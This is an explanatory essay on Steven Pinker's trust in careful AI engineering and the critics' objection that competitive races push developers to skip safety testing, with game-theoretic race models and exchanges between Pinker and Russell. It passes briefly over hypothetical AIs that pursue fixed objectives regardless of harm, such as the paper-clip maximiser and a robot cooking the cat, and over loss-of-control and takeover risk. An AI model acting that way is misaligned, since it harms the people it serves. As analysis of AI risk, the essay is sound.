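# Steven Pinker's confidence in careful AI engineering and the objection from competitive pressure

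## Why Pinker trusts engineers to make AI safe

Steven Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard University who writes on language, violence and human progress. Since 2018 he has also been a prominent sceptic of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One of his arguments is that engineers who build complicated machines add safeguards and test the machines before trusting them with anything important. He sees no sign that the builders of AI will behave differently. His critics include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Some critics answer that competition between companies or states will make developers less careful than their engineers know they should be. Critics who make this objection can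 accept that engineers have good sense but doubt that it will determine what their employers do.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker uses graphs to argue that people live longer, safer and richer lives than their ancestors did. In a chapter on existential threats, he responds to the objection that one catastrophe could undo all of this progress. He treats climate change and nuclear war as real and unsolved problems, but puts AI in the same class as the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software stored dates, which experts warned would bring down planes and power plants on the first day of 2000. In a Globe and Mail essay adapted from the book, Pinker recalls that the world spent a hundred billion dollars on reprogramming, and that many countries and small businesses that had made no preparations also had no trouble. He thinks false alarms do harm, because people have limited money and can worry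 about only so much, and because those who believe humanity is doomed have little reason to make sacrifices for it.

### The argument step by step

Pinker makes his central claim near the end of the book's passage on AI, which Popular Science adapted in spring 2018 as *We're told to fear robots*. He writes that once we set aside the fantasies, AI is like any other technology. Engineers develop it incrementally and design it to satisfy many conditions at once. It is "tested before it is implemented", and they keep adjusting it afterwards "for efficacy and safety".

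Building in increments matters because makers can see what each version does before they build the next. Designing for many conditions is Pinker's answer to stories about machines that pursue one goal and wreck everything else. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2018 episode *Steven Pinker*, he said that when people built cars, they did not forget the brakes because the goal of a car is to go fast. An autonomous car told to take the shortest route to the airport will not drive in a straight line through people, trees and fences. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard", he added the next year in a letter about the book. Testing matters most in the rest of this report, because it takes time and somebody has to decide to wait for the result.

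Pinker does not number his steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. A dangerous AI could do catastrophic damage only if people gave it great power without testing it.
2. Engineers are not foolish enough to do that.
3. Advanced societies have a culture of safety, a body of norms, rules and engineering habits that enforces care.
4. AI is a technology like any other, so the same care will extend to it.
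5. Catastrophe from careless deployment, that is, from putting an unsafe system to real use, is therefore not a serious prospect.

Pinker also argues that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate, a trait humans owe to natural selection. He considers superintelligence (AI that outperforms people across nearly all important tasks) an obscure notion, and told Russell in a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute that one could often replace the term with "magic". The competitive-pressure objection does not address either argument, because it concerns how carefully people behave, not whether machines might develop a will to dominate or become superintelligent.

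Pinker argues that an AI could gain power only if people handed it over, because a machine can do little alone. Without human cooperation, he writes in the Popular Science adaptation, an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. If an AI designed a faster chip for itself, somebody would still have to make the chip, in a fabrication plant that needs a great deal of energy, specialised equipment and materials from all over the world. On this view, an AI can cause disaster only if people decide to connect it to something that matters, so safety depends entirely on the character of the people who make that decision.

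Pinker is confident in engineers' character. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the "code of engineering" is that you do not give a system massive control before you have tested it, and he saw no signs that engineers would suddenly put an untested system in charge of a power plant. Lex Fridman, who builds and studies autonomous vehicles, agreed. He found it a little offensive to suggest that engineers would be clueless enough to leave safety out, and described lying awake over the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. This is decent evidence about what engineers care about, but weaker evidence about what a company will do when its engineers want another three months for testing.

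Pinker's confidence came with conditions, which his critics seldom quote. He said he would worry if the culture of engineering changed radically. He also allowed that some engineers may be irresponsible, and that legal and regulatory responsibility is needed to keep them from doing things that are "stupid by their own standards". That phrase comes close to the competitive-pressure objection, but Pinker has in mind the occasional reckless individual, whom the law can restrain. The objection is that competition might lead a whole firm of conscientious people to do what each of them thinks unwise.

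### The record on accidents

Pinker supports the part of his argument about the culture of safety with statistics. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, he reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. The graphs in *Enlightenment Now* cover plane crashes, car crashes, accidents at work, fire, drowning and lightning. Pinker told Fridman that he had not appreciated the scale of the change until he saw the graphs.

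Pinker's explanation is feedback, an idea he takes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Pinker writes that Western societies tolerated shocking rates of death and mutilation around 1900, but came to value human life more highly over the century. "Governments and engineers" then used accident statistics to bring in "countless regulations, devices, and design changes", and each round of changes improved the next set of statistics. He counts even ludicrously cautious rules, such as a ban on using a mobile phone near a petrol pump, as evidence of a society obsessed with safety. In his view, those who prophesy disaster from AI ignore this history and write as if engineers will suddenly hand control of the physical world to "untested machines".

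That phrase puts governments first, and the list starts with regulations. The culture of safety, as Pinker describes it, therefore includes not only engineers' habits of mind but also inspectors, laws and officials who record deaths, all of which can force a manufacturer to take care when it would rather not. This makes his case stronger than the version his opponents sometimes attack, in which safety depends entirely on engineers' good intentions. But it also means the case depends on whether AI developers face anything comparable. Accident deaths fell under rules written for cars, factories and aircraft, mostly after these had killed many people. Applying the figures to AI requires the further claim that AI is a technology like any other, which the figures cannot establish. Russell later attacked this part of the argument.

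Pinker based his comparison of AI to other technology on the state of AI as he saw it in 2018. He saw each system as an "idiot savant", good at the one job it was designed for and prone to fail even at that. One captioning program described a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He thought progress had come from faster chips and more data, with little new understanding of intelligence, so he saw no reason to expect a sudden leap too fast for the usual cycle of trial and repair. In *Enlightenment Wars*, a reply to critics a year after the book, he still called the general AI that would displace humans "a sci-fi fantasy".

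### "Self-refuting" scenarios and the doomsday computer

Pinker's best-known argument against AI catastrophe is that the stories refute themselves. He targets stories in which an AI follows an instruction too literally. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI told to make paper clips turns all available matter into paper clips, including people. In the Popular Science version, he writes that believing such a story requires believing two absurd things. The first is that humans are gifted enough to design an all-knowing and all-powerful machine, yet "so moronic" that they would put it in charge of everything before testing it. The second is that the AI is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet so dim that it misunderstands a simple request.

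Whether the machine is absurd depends on how one defines intelligence. Pinker holds that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends, so a system that couldn't do these things would not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, finds this hard to reconcile with Pinker's insistence elsewhere that intelligence and goals are separate. If they are separate, a highly intelligent system could pursue a goal that looks insane to us, as some highly intelligent people have.

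The absurdity about the designers is the one that bears on care, and it is a strong objection to a story in which clever people simply forget to run a test. But Pinker's sentence has humans both designing the machine and handing it control, and he treats them as one person, who would have to be both a genius and a fool. If they are instead several companies, or a laboratory and the executives above it, the contradiction goes away. The engineers may know that more testing would be wise while somebody else, for reasons that are not stupid, decides to go ahead.

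Pinker makes the same assumption in his advice about a doomsday computer. He grants that one can always imagine a machine that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, but says the way to deal with it is straightforward: "Don't build one." This advice is unanswerable for a single builder, but when there are many, it works only if everyone who could build the machine follows it.

Aaronson writes that anyone who relies on programmers choosing not to build something destructive has to address the fact that humans built nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He adds that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain than a bomb, since anyone could copy its code.

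Pinker had brought up the bomb himself when he spoke with Fridman. He called building it "a massive mistake". The Allies started because they feared that the Nazis might get there first, he said, and the project was hard to stop once it had begun. He doubted that this was inevitable. Without the Second World War there might have been no bomb, and governments have decided against other weapons, such as planes that would spray poison gas over cities. He also rejected the comparison with AI, because nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are meant to destroy things. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI developers mean harm, but it is a weaker answer to his own account of the bomb, in which responsible people kept working on something terrible because they were afraid of who else might finish it.

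In 2018 Pinker had a further reason not to picture several builders at once, because he did not think there were any. "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI", he wrote, meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thought the concept "barely coherent" and the product "commercially dubious". In the interview with Fridman, he said that nobody has bothered to make an exact synthetic copy of wood or cotton, because the real materials are already there and cheap, and he suspected that nobody would pursue an exact copy of human intelligence to completion either. People who want a machine to diagnose cancer or predict the weather want it to do better than a human, and do not care whether it works like one. Pinker's statement about projects no longer holds, because several companies have made general-purpose AI their explicit aim, as the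 interviewer said to Russell in a World Economic Forum podcast.

### The remark about bridges

Pinker ends his argument for treating AI as ordinary engineering with a remark of Russell's. Civil engineers, Russell observed, have no special term for making bridges "that don't fall down", because they take staying up to be part of what a bridge is. Pinker takes this to mean that AI which is beneficial rather than dangerous is simply AI. He repeated the line to Russell in their conversation for the Future of Life Institute, adding that an AI which avoids idiotic side effects is "not AI with extra safeguards", since avoiding them is what intelligence consists of.

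Russell meant something different from Pinker. He was describing a standard that his field ought to adopt, and complaining that it had not. A 2017 discussion thread, *Couldn't the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on*, quotes the remark at greater length. Russell first proposes that researchers stop doing AI in the simple sense of making systems better at decisions. He then says they should think about AI as civil engineers think about bridges, and of course design systems to act in line with what people want. Pinker leaves out Russell's next point, that doing so is "a difficult unsolved problem" that had not been on the research agenda up to that point.

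Russell's other statements from those years fit this reading. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a 2015 interview in Quanta Magazine, he said that the field's goal should be AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. Asked how to do that, he replied, "That's the question I'm working on right now." An essay he wrote for Edge ends by calling for the goals of AI to shift away from pure intelligence. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) shortened the bridge remark to "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI" and listed continuing theoretical work directly beneath it. Civil engineers can drop the words "that don't fall down" because they have long known how to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Russell's point was that nobody yet knew how to do the equivalent for a highly capable AI.

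In January 2019 the writer Phil Torres objected in Salon that *Enlightenment Now* counted Russell among the experts who dismiss the danger. Pinker answered in a letter, which Why Evolution Is True published as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He accused Russell of a "two-step" of first imagining an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards, then announcing that we must have safeguards. Pinker agreed that safeguards are necessary, and said that is why no one would ever build such a technology without them. He also noted that Russell's own essay gives five reasons for optimism, which he saw as reasons to think the fear was ill-conceived in the first place.

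The Edge essay gives the five reasons just after warning that the problem will not be easy in practice. Four are technical, such as the huge written record from which a machine could learn what people value. The other is economic, and on this point Russell is closer to Pinker than either of them acknowledges. He expected firms to have "solid economic incentives" to get the problem right once machines moved into people's homes. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, he gave the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven for dinner. He said that one or two incidents like that would make people lose confidence and stop buying the robots. Customers can punish the careless firm in this case because they see what went wrong and the damage is limited to one household.

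## How competition can defeat caution

Critics who point to competitive pressure can agree with Pinker that AI engineers are careful. They argue that an executive, a board or a government, rather than the engineers, decides what a company deploys, and may fear a rival more than an accident.

In this debate, a race is a contest in which being first is worth much more than being second, so a competitor that spends time on safety can lose. A race threatens caution when nobody can hold every rival to the same standard. In 2018, the year Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, OpenAI warned in its Charter that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful project with good aims came close to building AGI first.

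The competitive-pressure objection is distinct from other reasons to doubt Pinker. Russell told CNN in 2023 that there is "no way to show" that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are safe, because nobody understands how they work. If he is right, a developer with no rivals and unlimited time could test faithfully and still deploy something dangerous. The competitive-pressure objection applies even if the tests are perfect, because a developer in a race may skip them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, worries separately about "the next Dr. Evil", who removes the safety catch in order to take over the world. The competitive-pressure objection requires neither such a villain nor the "moronic" designers whom Pinker ridicules, since it applies even to capable developers who would much rather that nobody got hurt.

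### Two developers and a shortcut

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Two equally able companies are building the same powerful system, and each can either test it fully or cut its testing. A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if either company causes a disaster. Here e is how much the company minds losing. If only one company cuts its testing, that company wins; otherwise each is equally likely to win. A fully tested system is safe, but a winner that cut its testing causes a disaster with probability p.

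Let e be 0.6, so that coming second safely is worth 0.4. The average scores are then as follows.

| Choice | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 0.70 each | 0.70 each |
| Only one cuts testing | 0.90 for the cutter, 0.36 for its rival | 0.60 for the cutter, 0.24 for its rival |
| Both cut testing | 0.63 each | 0.42 each |

When p is 0.1, a company does better by cutting testing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.90 instead of 0.70 if the rival is careful, and 0.63 instead of 0.36 if the rival cuts too. So both cut, and both end up worse off than if they had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has misjudged the danger, and each would sign a binding agreement for both to test fully.

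When p is 0.4, a company that cuts alone gets 0.60, less than the 0.70 it would get by staying careful, so if both companies are careful, neither has a reason to change. In general, a company scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e), or 1 − e/2, when both are careful, and 1 − p when it cuts alone. Cutting against a careful rival therefore scores higher only when p is below e/2, which is 0.3 here. The less a company minds losing, the less danger it takes to keep it careful.

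At p = 0.4, it is also stable for both companies to cut testing. A company that turns careful on its own lowers its expected payoff from 0.42 to 0.24, because its rival wins and the risk of disaster stays at 40 percent. A sensible company should therefore test fully only if it thinks its rival is at least 64 percent likely to do the same. If p were 0.9, a 5 percent chance would be enough.

Now suppose the danger is really 0.4 but both companies believe it is 0.1. Each expects to gain by cutting, so both cut, and each gets 0.42 when it could have had 0.70. One mistaken company is enough to make both cut, because if it is going to cut regardless, a rival that knows the true danger still does better by cutting too.

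This example partly supports Pinker. When all the companies can see a danger, they restrain themselves, without a regulator or unusual virtue. But the restraint disappears if they disagree about the danger or do not trust each other to act on it. Testing is the usual way to settle such disagreements. If Russell is right that nobody can show whether these systems are safe, developers will keep different estimates of p, and the most optimistic can pressure the rest to keep up.

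The example also assumes that a disaster is no worse than losing the prize. For everyone else it could be far worse. Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide to risk it. A company that took this harm into account would be more careful. If it counted a disaster as a loss five times as large as the gain from winning, it would stop cutting testing against a careful rival once p reached 0.05, rather than 0.3. Outsiders who do not care which company wins would want full testing at any value of p.

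### More rivals, more hostility, more information

The example simplifies a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published through the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Any number of teams compete. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works safely equals its safety level. When μ is high, skill matters more than taking risks. As in the example, e, called enmity in the paper, measures how much a team minds losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

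If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams sets its safety at μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. A team that reduces its safety slightly gains the same small advantage regardless of the number of rivals. But with more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry that its own AI will fail. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero.

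The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities choose full safety. If each knows its own capability, the risk is 33 percent, and if each knows both, it is 42 percent. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by neglecting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, however, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

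According to the paper's summary, "each team takes the correct amount of safety precautions", meaning the correct amount for that team. No team in the model acts foolishly, yet the risk can still be very high. This result follows from strong assumptions, not from observations of AI companies. The model assumes that skimping on safety always makes a team faster, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that the teams choose once, with no chance to react to each other.

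Later modellers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which fits the older result about the number of competitors. The paper also distinguishes the pressure to race created by the contest itself from the pressure due to impatience and to the externality. This distinction matters for the objection because a monopolist could also move too fast.

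### When rivals can react

Real companies watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

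The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. The effective hazard summarizes this danger in a single number, which is compared with two cutoffs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level with each other and with safety research cannot sustain a permanent safe pace.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
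- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The last case has no counterpart in the two-company example, where care by one company alone achieved nothing. Here the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead, so a leader that slows down reduces it. This is the most encouraging result for Pinker in the literature on races, because selfish firms hold back to protect their own profits. Firms that also cared about the victims would hold back more readily. But if safety research starts far enough behind, the leader never stops racing, because it would lose too much by waiting.

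Secrecy weakens restraint further. A firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival then responds too late to take that lead away. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if each would soon notice the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators see models that a company has not yet deployed. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safer, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to work out how much risk they need to take. When firms compete repeatedly, they can use it to catch cheating, and the prospect of getting caught deters them from cheating.

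There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous move into account, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The experimenters concluded that competition shaped these choices, and that attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. The participants were not running companies or risking their lives, so the finding may not apply to decisions at real companies. Still, it is a reason not to rely too much on engineers' good character, since someone who is careful when ahead may become reckless after falling behind.

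### Races between companies

Russell has often described AI companies as caught in a race of this kind. In The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he said that the heads of these companies feel unable to leave the race because investors would replace anyone who tried. He gave Agence France-Presse the same account in February 2026, in an interview published by Courthouse News as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. He believes that each chief executive "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". In a deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the head of Google DeepMind had told him much the same.

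These are mostly Russell's reports of private conversations, and an executive who blames the race is also excusing himself. Russell gave the deposition as a paid expert for Elon Musk's side in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the trial, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), he said that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead. If he is right, ordinary competition becomes a race. But an incentive to cut corners does not prove that a particular company has done so, and eWeek, in *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, pointed out that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment.

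Russell explains how the pressure would reach the engineers. He told the podcast that every major AI company has a safety division, but that these divisions cannot really stop a release. He thinks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind take safety more seriously than some others, but that even they cannot let themselves fall behind, because investors would quickly move their money elsewhere. Customers and ambitious researchers can also leave for a rival.

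Governments can at least regulate companies. A law that requires every company to run the same tests removes the advantage of skipping them, and liability makes a company pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. In his 2022 essay, Russell again expected economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, this time because one company's failure can damage a whole industry. But each company would prefer its rivals to bear the cost of protecting the industry's reputation, which weakens that incentive.

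Competition has defeated caution even in aviation, one of Pinker's success stories. Boeing rushed out its 737 Max to compete with Airbus, without adequate testing or pilot training, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the model until Boeing had fixed it. Pinker describes this kind of feedback from accidents to rules, but here it began only after 346 people had died. Russell told the podcast that the head of a leading AI company regards a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. The executive had already asked governments to act, and they had refused.

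Russell and more than 30,000 others signed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The pause was meant to address competitive pressure without waiting for a disaster. If it had applied to everyone, no company would have fallen behind by pausing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that the letter warned of a race to the bottom in which laboratories have an incentive to cut corners on safety.

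### Races between states

No higher authority can regulate the United States and China the way a government regulates its companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

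In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both are likely to speed up. When the risks outweigh the advantage, they may still speed up, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable, much as in the two-company example with p at 0.4. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the danger, which requires each government to be worried and to know that the other is too.

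Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a state must think losing control of its AI would be before it will pause development. In their model, two states either race or pause, and the winner of a race has a 15 percent chance of losing control. In the case where the states are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, a state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it thinks losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30 percent lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

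The paper concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests and that growing public and official concern is bringing a moratorium closer, though it concedes that the room for one still looks limited. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. The calculation does not depend on their support for a ban, but the 15 percent is the authors' own estimate, drawn from surveys of experts, and no one knows what values real governments would put into the formulas.

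Some critics of racing reject the prisoner's dilemma altogether. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that advocates of racing overestimate what a country would gain by winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. On this view, a government that treats a race as inevitable helps cause it. Pinker took a similar view of the atomic bomb when he doubted that anyone had to build it.

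Even two governments that both wanted to hold back would have to check on each other. A regulator can demand to see a company's unreleased models, but a state cannot inspect a rival's laboratories without the rival's consent. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, restraint would be harder to sustain between the two countries than between companies under the same law, because each country takes a long time to find out what the other has built.

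## What Pinker and his critics have said to each other

Pinker and his critics have argued mostly about what an intelligent machine would do, and have said little about competition. The most direct attack on Pinker's appeal to a culture of safety is Russell's 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his book *Human Compatible*.

### Russell on the culture of safety

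Russell found it strange that Pinker offered the culture of safety as a reason not to call attention to the risks of AI. When such a culture works, people point out how a system could fail and then find ways to prevent the failure. Russell thought AI could fail because, under what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it at the expense of anything they forgot to mention. He added that our advanced culture of safety "has produced Chernobyl, Fukushima, and runaway global warming".

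These cases show that careful societies can fail badly, but only global warming has much to do with rivalry. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl and had no competitor. Officials knew from a 1983 test at another plant that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, but they did not make this clear to the operators. Fukushima belonged to a regional monopoly, and the Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Global warming fits the competitive-pressure objection better because a firm or country that burns less fuel bears the cost alone but shares the benefit with everyone.

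Pinker replied when he and Russell met for the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He said he obviously favoured testing systems before using them and trying to anticipate their failures. Perhaps, he added, he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", and its members did need a warning against building a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. He may not have meant this very seriously, since he went on to doubt that anyone would give such a machine power. Even if he did, his concession was about engineers' judgement, and the competitive-pressure objection doesn't depend on that judgement being poor.

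Russell answered that testing could not give much confidence. Intel tested its Pentium chip with billions of multiplications and still missed a fault that produced wrong answers. To test a machine more capable than humanity, engineers would have to simulate all the ways it might use the world to reach its goal. His argument is about whether good tests exist. A developer who accepts it might wait for better methods, or might decide that more testing isn't worth the delay, especially if a rival is close.

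### Fossil fuels and clicks

Russell came closest to discussing competition when he described an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggests viewing the fossil fuel industry as an AI system. On this view, a corporation works like an algorithm that maximises a badly chosen objective, such as quarterly profits, regardless of the harm to everyone else. The people inside it are parts of the algorithm. Their own preferences about the future count for little, and their jobs gradually change those preferences. Russell said that people pointed out the danger a hundred years ago and that the industry outwitted the rest of the human race.

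Pinker offered a simpler explanation. He said that everyone wants energy and that coal, oil and gas are the easiest way to get it, while "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". This describes an externality, though he did not present it as a concession. The competitive-pressure objection relies on an externality to explain why developers would take risks that outsiders would refuse. On Pinker's account, people who were neither fools nor villains did enormous damage because others suffered the effects.

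Pinker conceded only part of what the objection requires. An externality can make a company careless even if it has no rivals, but the objection also requires that a company that stops to test will lose ground to one that doesn't, and he said nothing about that. A defender could add that oil does its damage slowly and far away, whereas a company whose AI went badly wrong might be among the first to suffer. This reply works for moderate accidents, but a company can't lose more than everything it has, so once an accident is large enough to ruin it, harm to additional victims doesn't increase its loss.

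For climate change, a harm that market prices leave out, *Enlightenment Now* recommends a price on carbon, nuclear power and strong international cooperation. Pinker calls himself "conditionally optimistic" because he thinks the problem can be solved but will not solve itself. Aaronson endorsed all of these measures in his review but asked what signs there were that anything close to them would happen. He imagined prisoners who could escape if all of them believed in the attempt, where an inmate who sees that the others don't believe in it reasonably concludes that he will die in prison.

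Aaronson was writing about climate change, and he considered AI a less pressing danger than several more prosaic ones. But his prisoners are in the same position as the two companies in the earlier example when the danger is high. Each company will be careful only if it expects the other to be careful too. Pinker treats climate change as a problem that people must organise themselves to solve, but he treats AI safety as something engineers take care of as part of their ordinary work.

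Russell gave his other example in his closing remarks, which came after Pinker's, so Pinker had no chance to answer it. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had told Russell that one would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, or how often people click on what a site shows them. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

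In Russell's Facebook example, clever people did what Pinker thinks no one would do, but they also noticed the problem and changed course, as he expects engineers to. The example would support the competitive-pressure objection only if Facebook had known from the start that it was making a mistake and gone ahead for fear of a rival, which Russell did not claim.

### Exotic scenarios and limited worry

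Pinker's other replies to Russell were about the scenarios. He thought an AI that cures cancer by experimenting on the whole human race was too far from a reasonable failure to guide ordinary safety engineering. In the 2019 letter published by Why Evolution Is True, he had similarly written that the havoc that might result from a machine built only to make paper clips is "exactly why no one would ever implement" one. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres, whose article had prompted the letter, accuses Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men."

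Pinker reasons that because something would be a disaster, no one will do it. This inference works for a single sensible builder but fails when competing builders face a prisoner's dilemma. His advice about the doomsday computer has the same limitation.

Pinker also told Russell that society has a limited "worry budget". He said that people in the 1970s feared petroleum would run out, but the problem turned out to be too much of it. He argued that if a tiny chance of extinction justified any expense, it would justify defences against toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody ought to ask whether that was a good idea.

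Pinker took the complaint further in 2023, in emails to the writer Richard Hanania. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who fear AI pile one dubious assumption on another until their argument no longer rests on experience. He is right that long chains of assumptions weaken an argument. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third. But the argument that rivals skimp on testing takes few steps and can be checked against cases in other industries. His complaint has force against the further claim that skimped testing would lead to human extinction, which takes many more steps to argue.

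Russell's forecast in 2020 was closer to Pinker's than their disagreement suggests. He did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, and he expected early warnings. If nobody could work out how to respond, he thought people would probably either severely restrict further development or find a way to make the systems provably safe. But restrictions work only if every capable developer obeys them, and Russell did not say who would enforce them. Competitive pressure is therefore an objection to his optimism as well as Pinker's, and he was much gloomier when he later described executives who feel unable to leave the race.

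### The race argument, put to Pinker directly

In the 2023 conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the podcaster Joseph Walker told Pinker that the people to worry about are the worst or most incompetent, and that a race to the bottom makes matters worse because whoever cuts corners on safety will reach AGI sooner. Pinker replied that a more sophisticated system takes more people to build, and that large groups fall under "the ordinary constraints and demands of any company". He said a teenager in a basement will not defeat all the technology companies and governments put together. He granted that malevolent people might use AI to engineer a virus, and said nobody knows whether the defenders would outsmart them.

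Pinker had addressed the danger of a lone actor but not the race between companies. Companies ordinarily have to keep up with their competitors, and the size of an AI project doesn't relieve that pressure, even though it protects the world from a lone teenager. Pinker also didn't answer the race argument in his letter about Torres or in his conversations with Fridman and Russell.

Another of Pinker's remarks to Walker suggests a possible answer. Walker had cited an estimate of 300 AI researchers for every one working on AGI safety, and Pinker said that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher. Nobody has one team to design a bicycle tyre that holds air and another to stop it from blowing out. Pinker did not go on to draw a conclusion about competition, but one could argue that if safety is part of what makes a product work, a careless company will make worse products and lose customers,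 so competition will favour care. This is plausible for faults that buyers soon notice, but much less so for a rare catastrophe, because the careless product reaches the market earlier and looks as good as the careful one until the catastrophe happens.

Later in the conversation Pinker came close to a theory of races between states. The physicist David Deutsch, the other guest, objected to moratoria because he thought bad actors would ignore them if they could gain a military advantage. Pinker suggested that a society could decline to start an enormous project. He doubted, as he had with Fridman, that the atomic bomb was inevitable, and pointed out that no one has mounted a Manhattan Project to set off tsunamis. Deutsch thought that falling costs would have produced the bomb by now anyway. Pinker wondered whether costs fall like that only after some country has made the first investment.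 If he is right, races are avoidable until someone makes that investment, which companies and governments have already done with AI.

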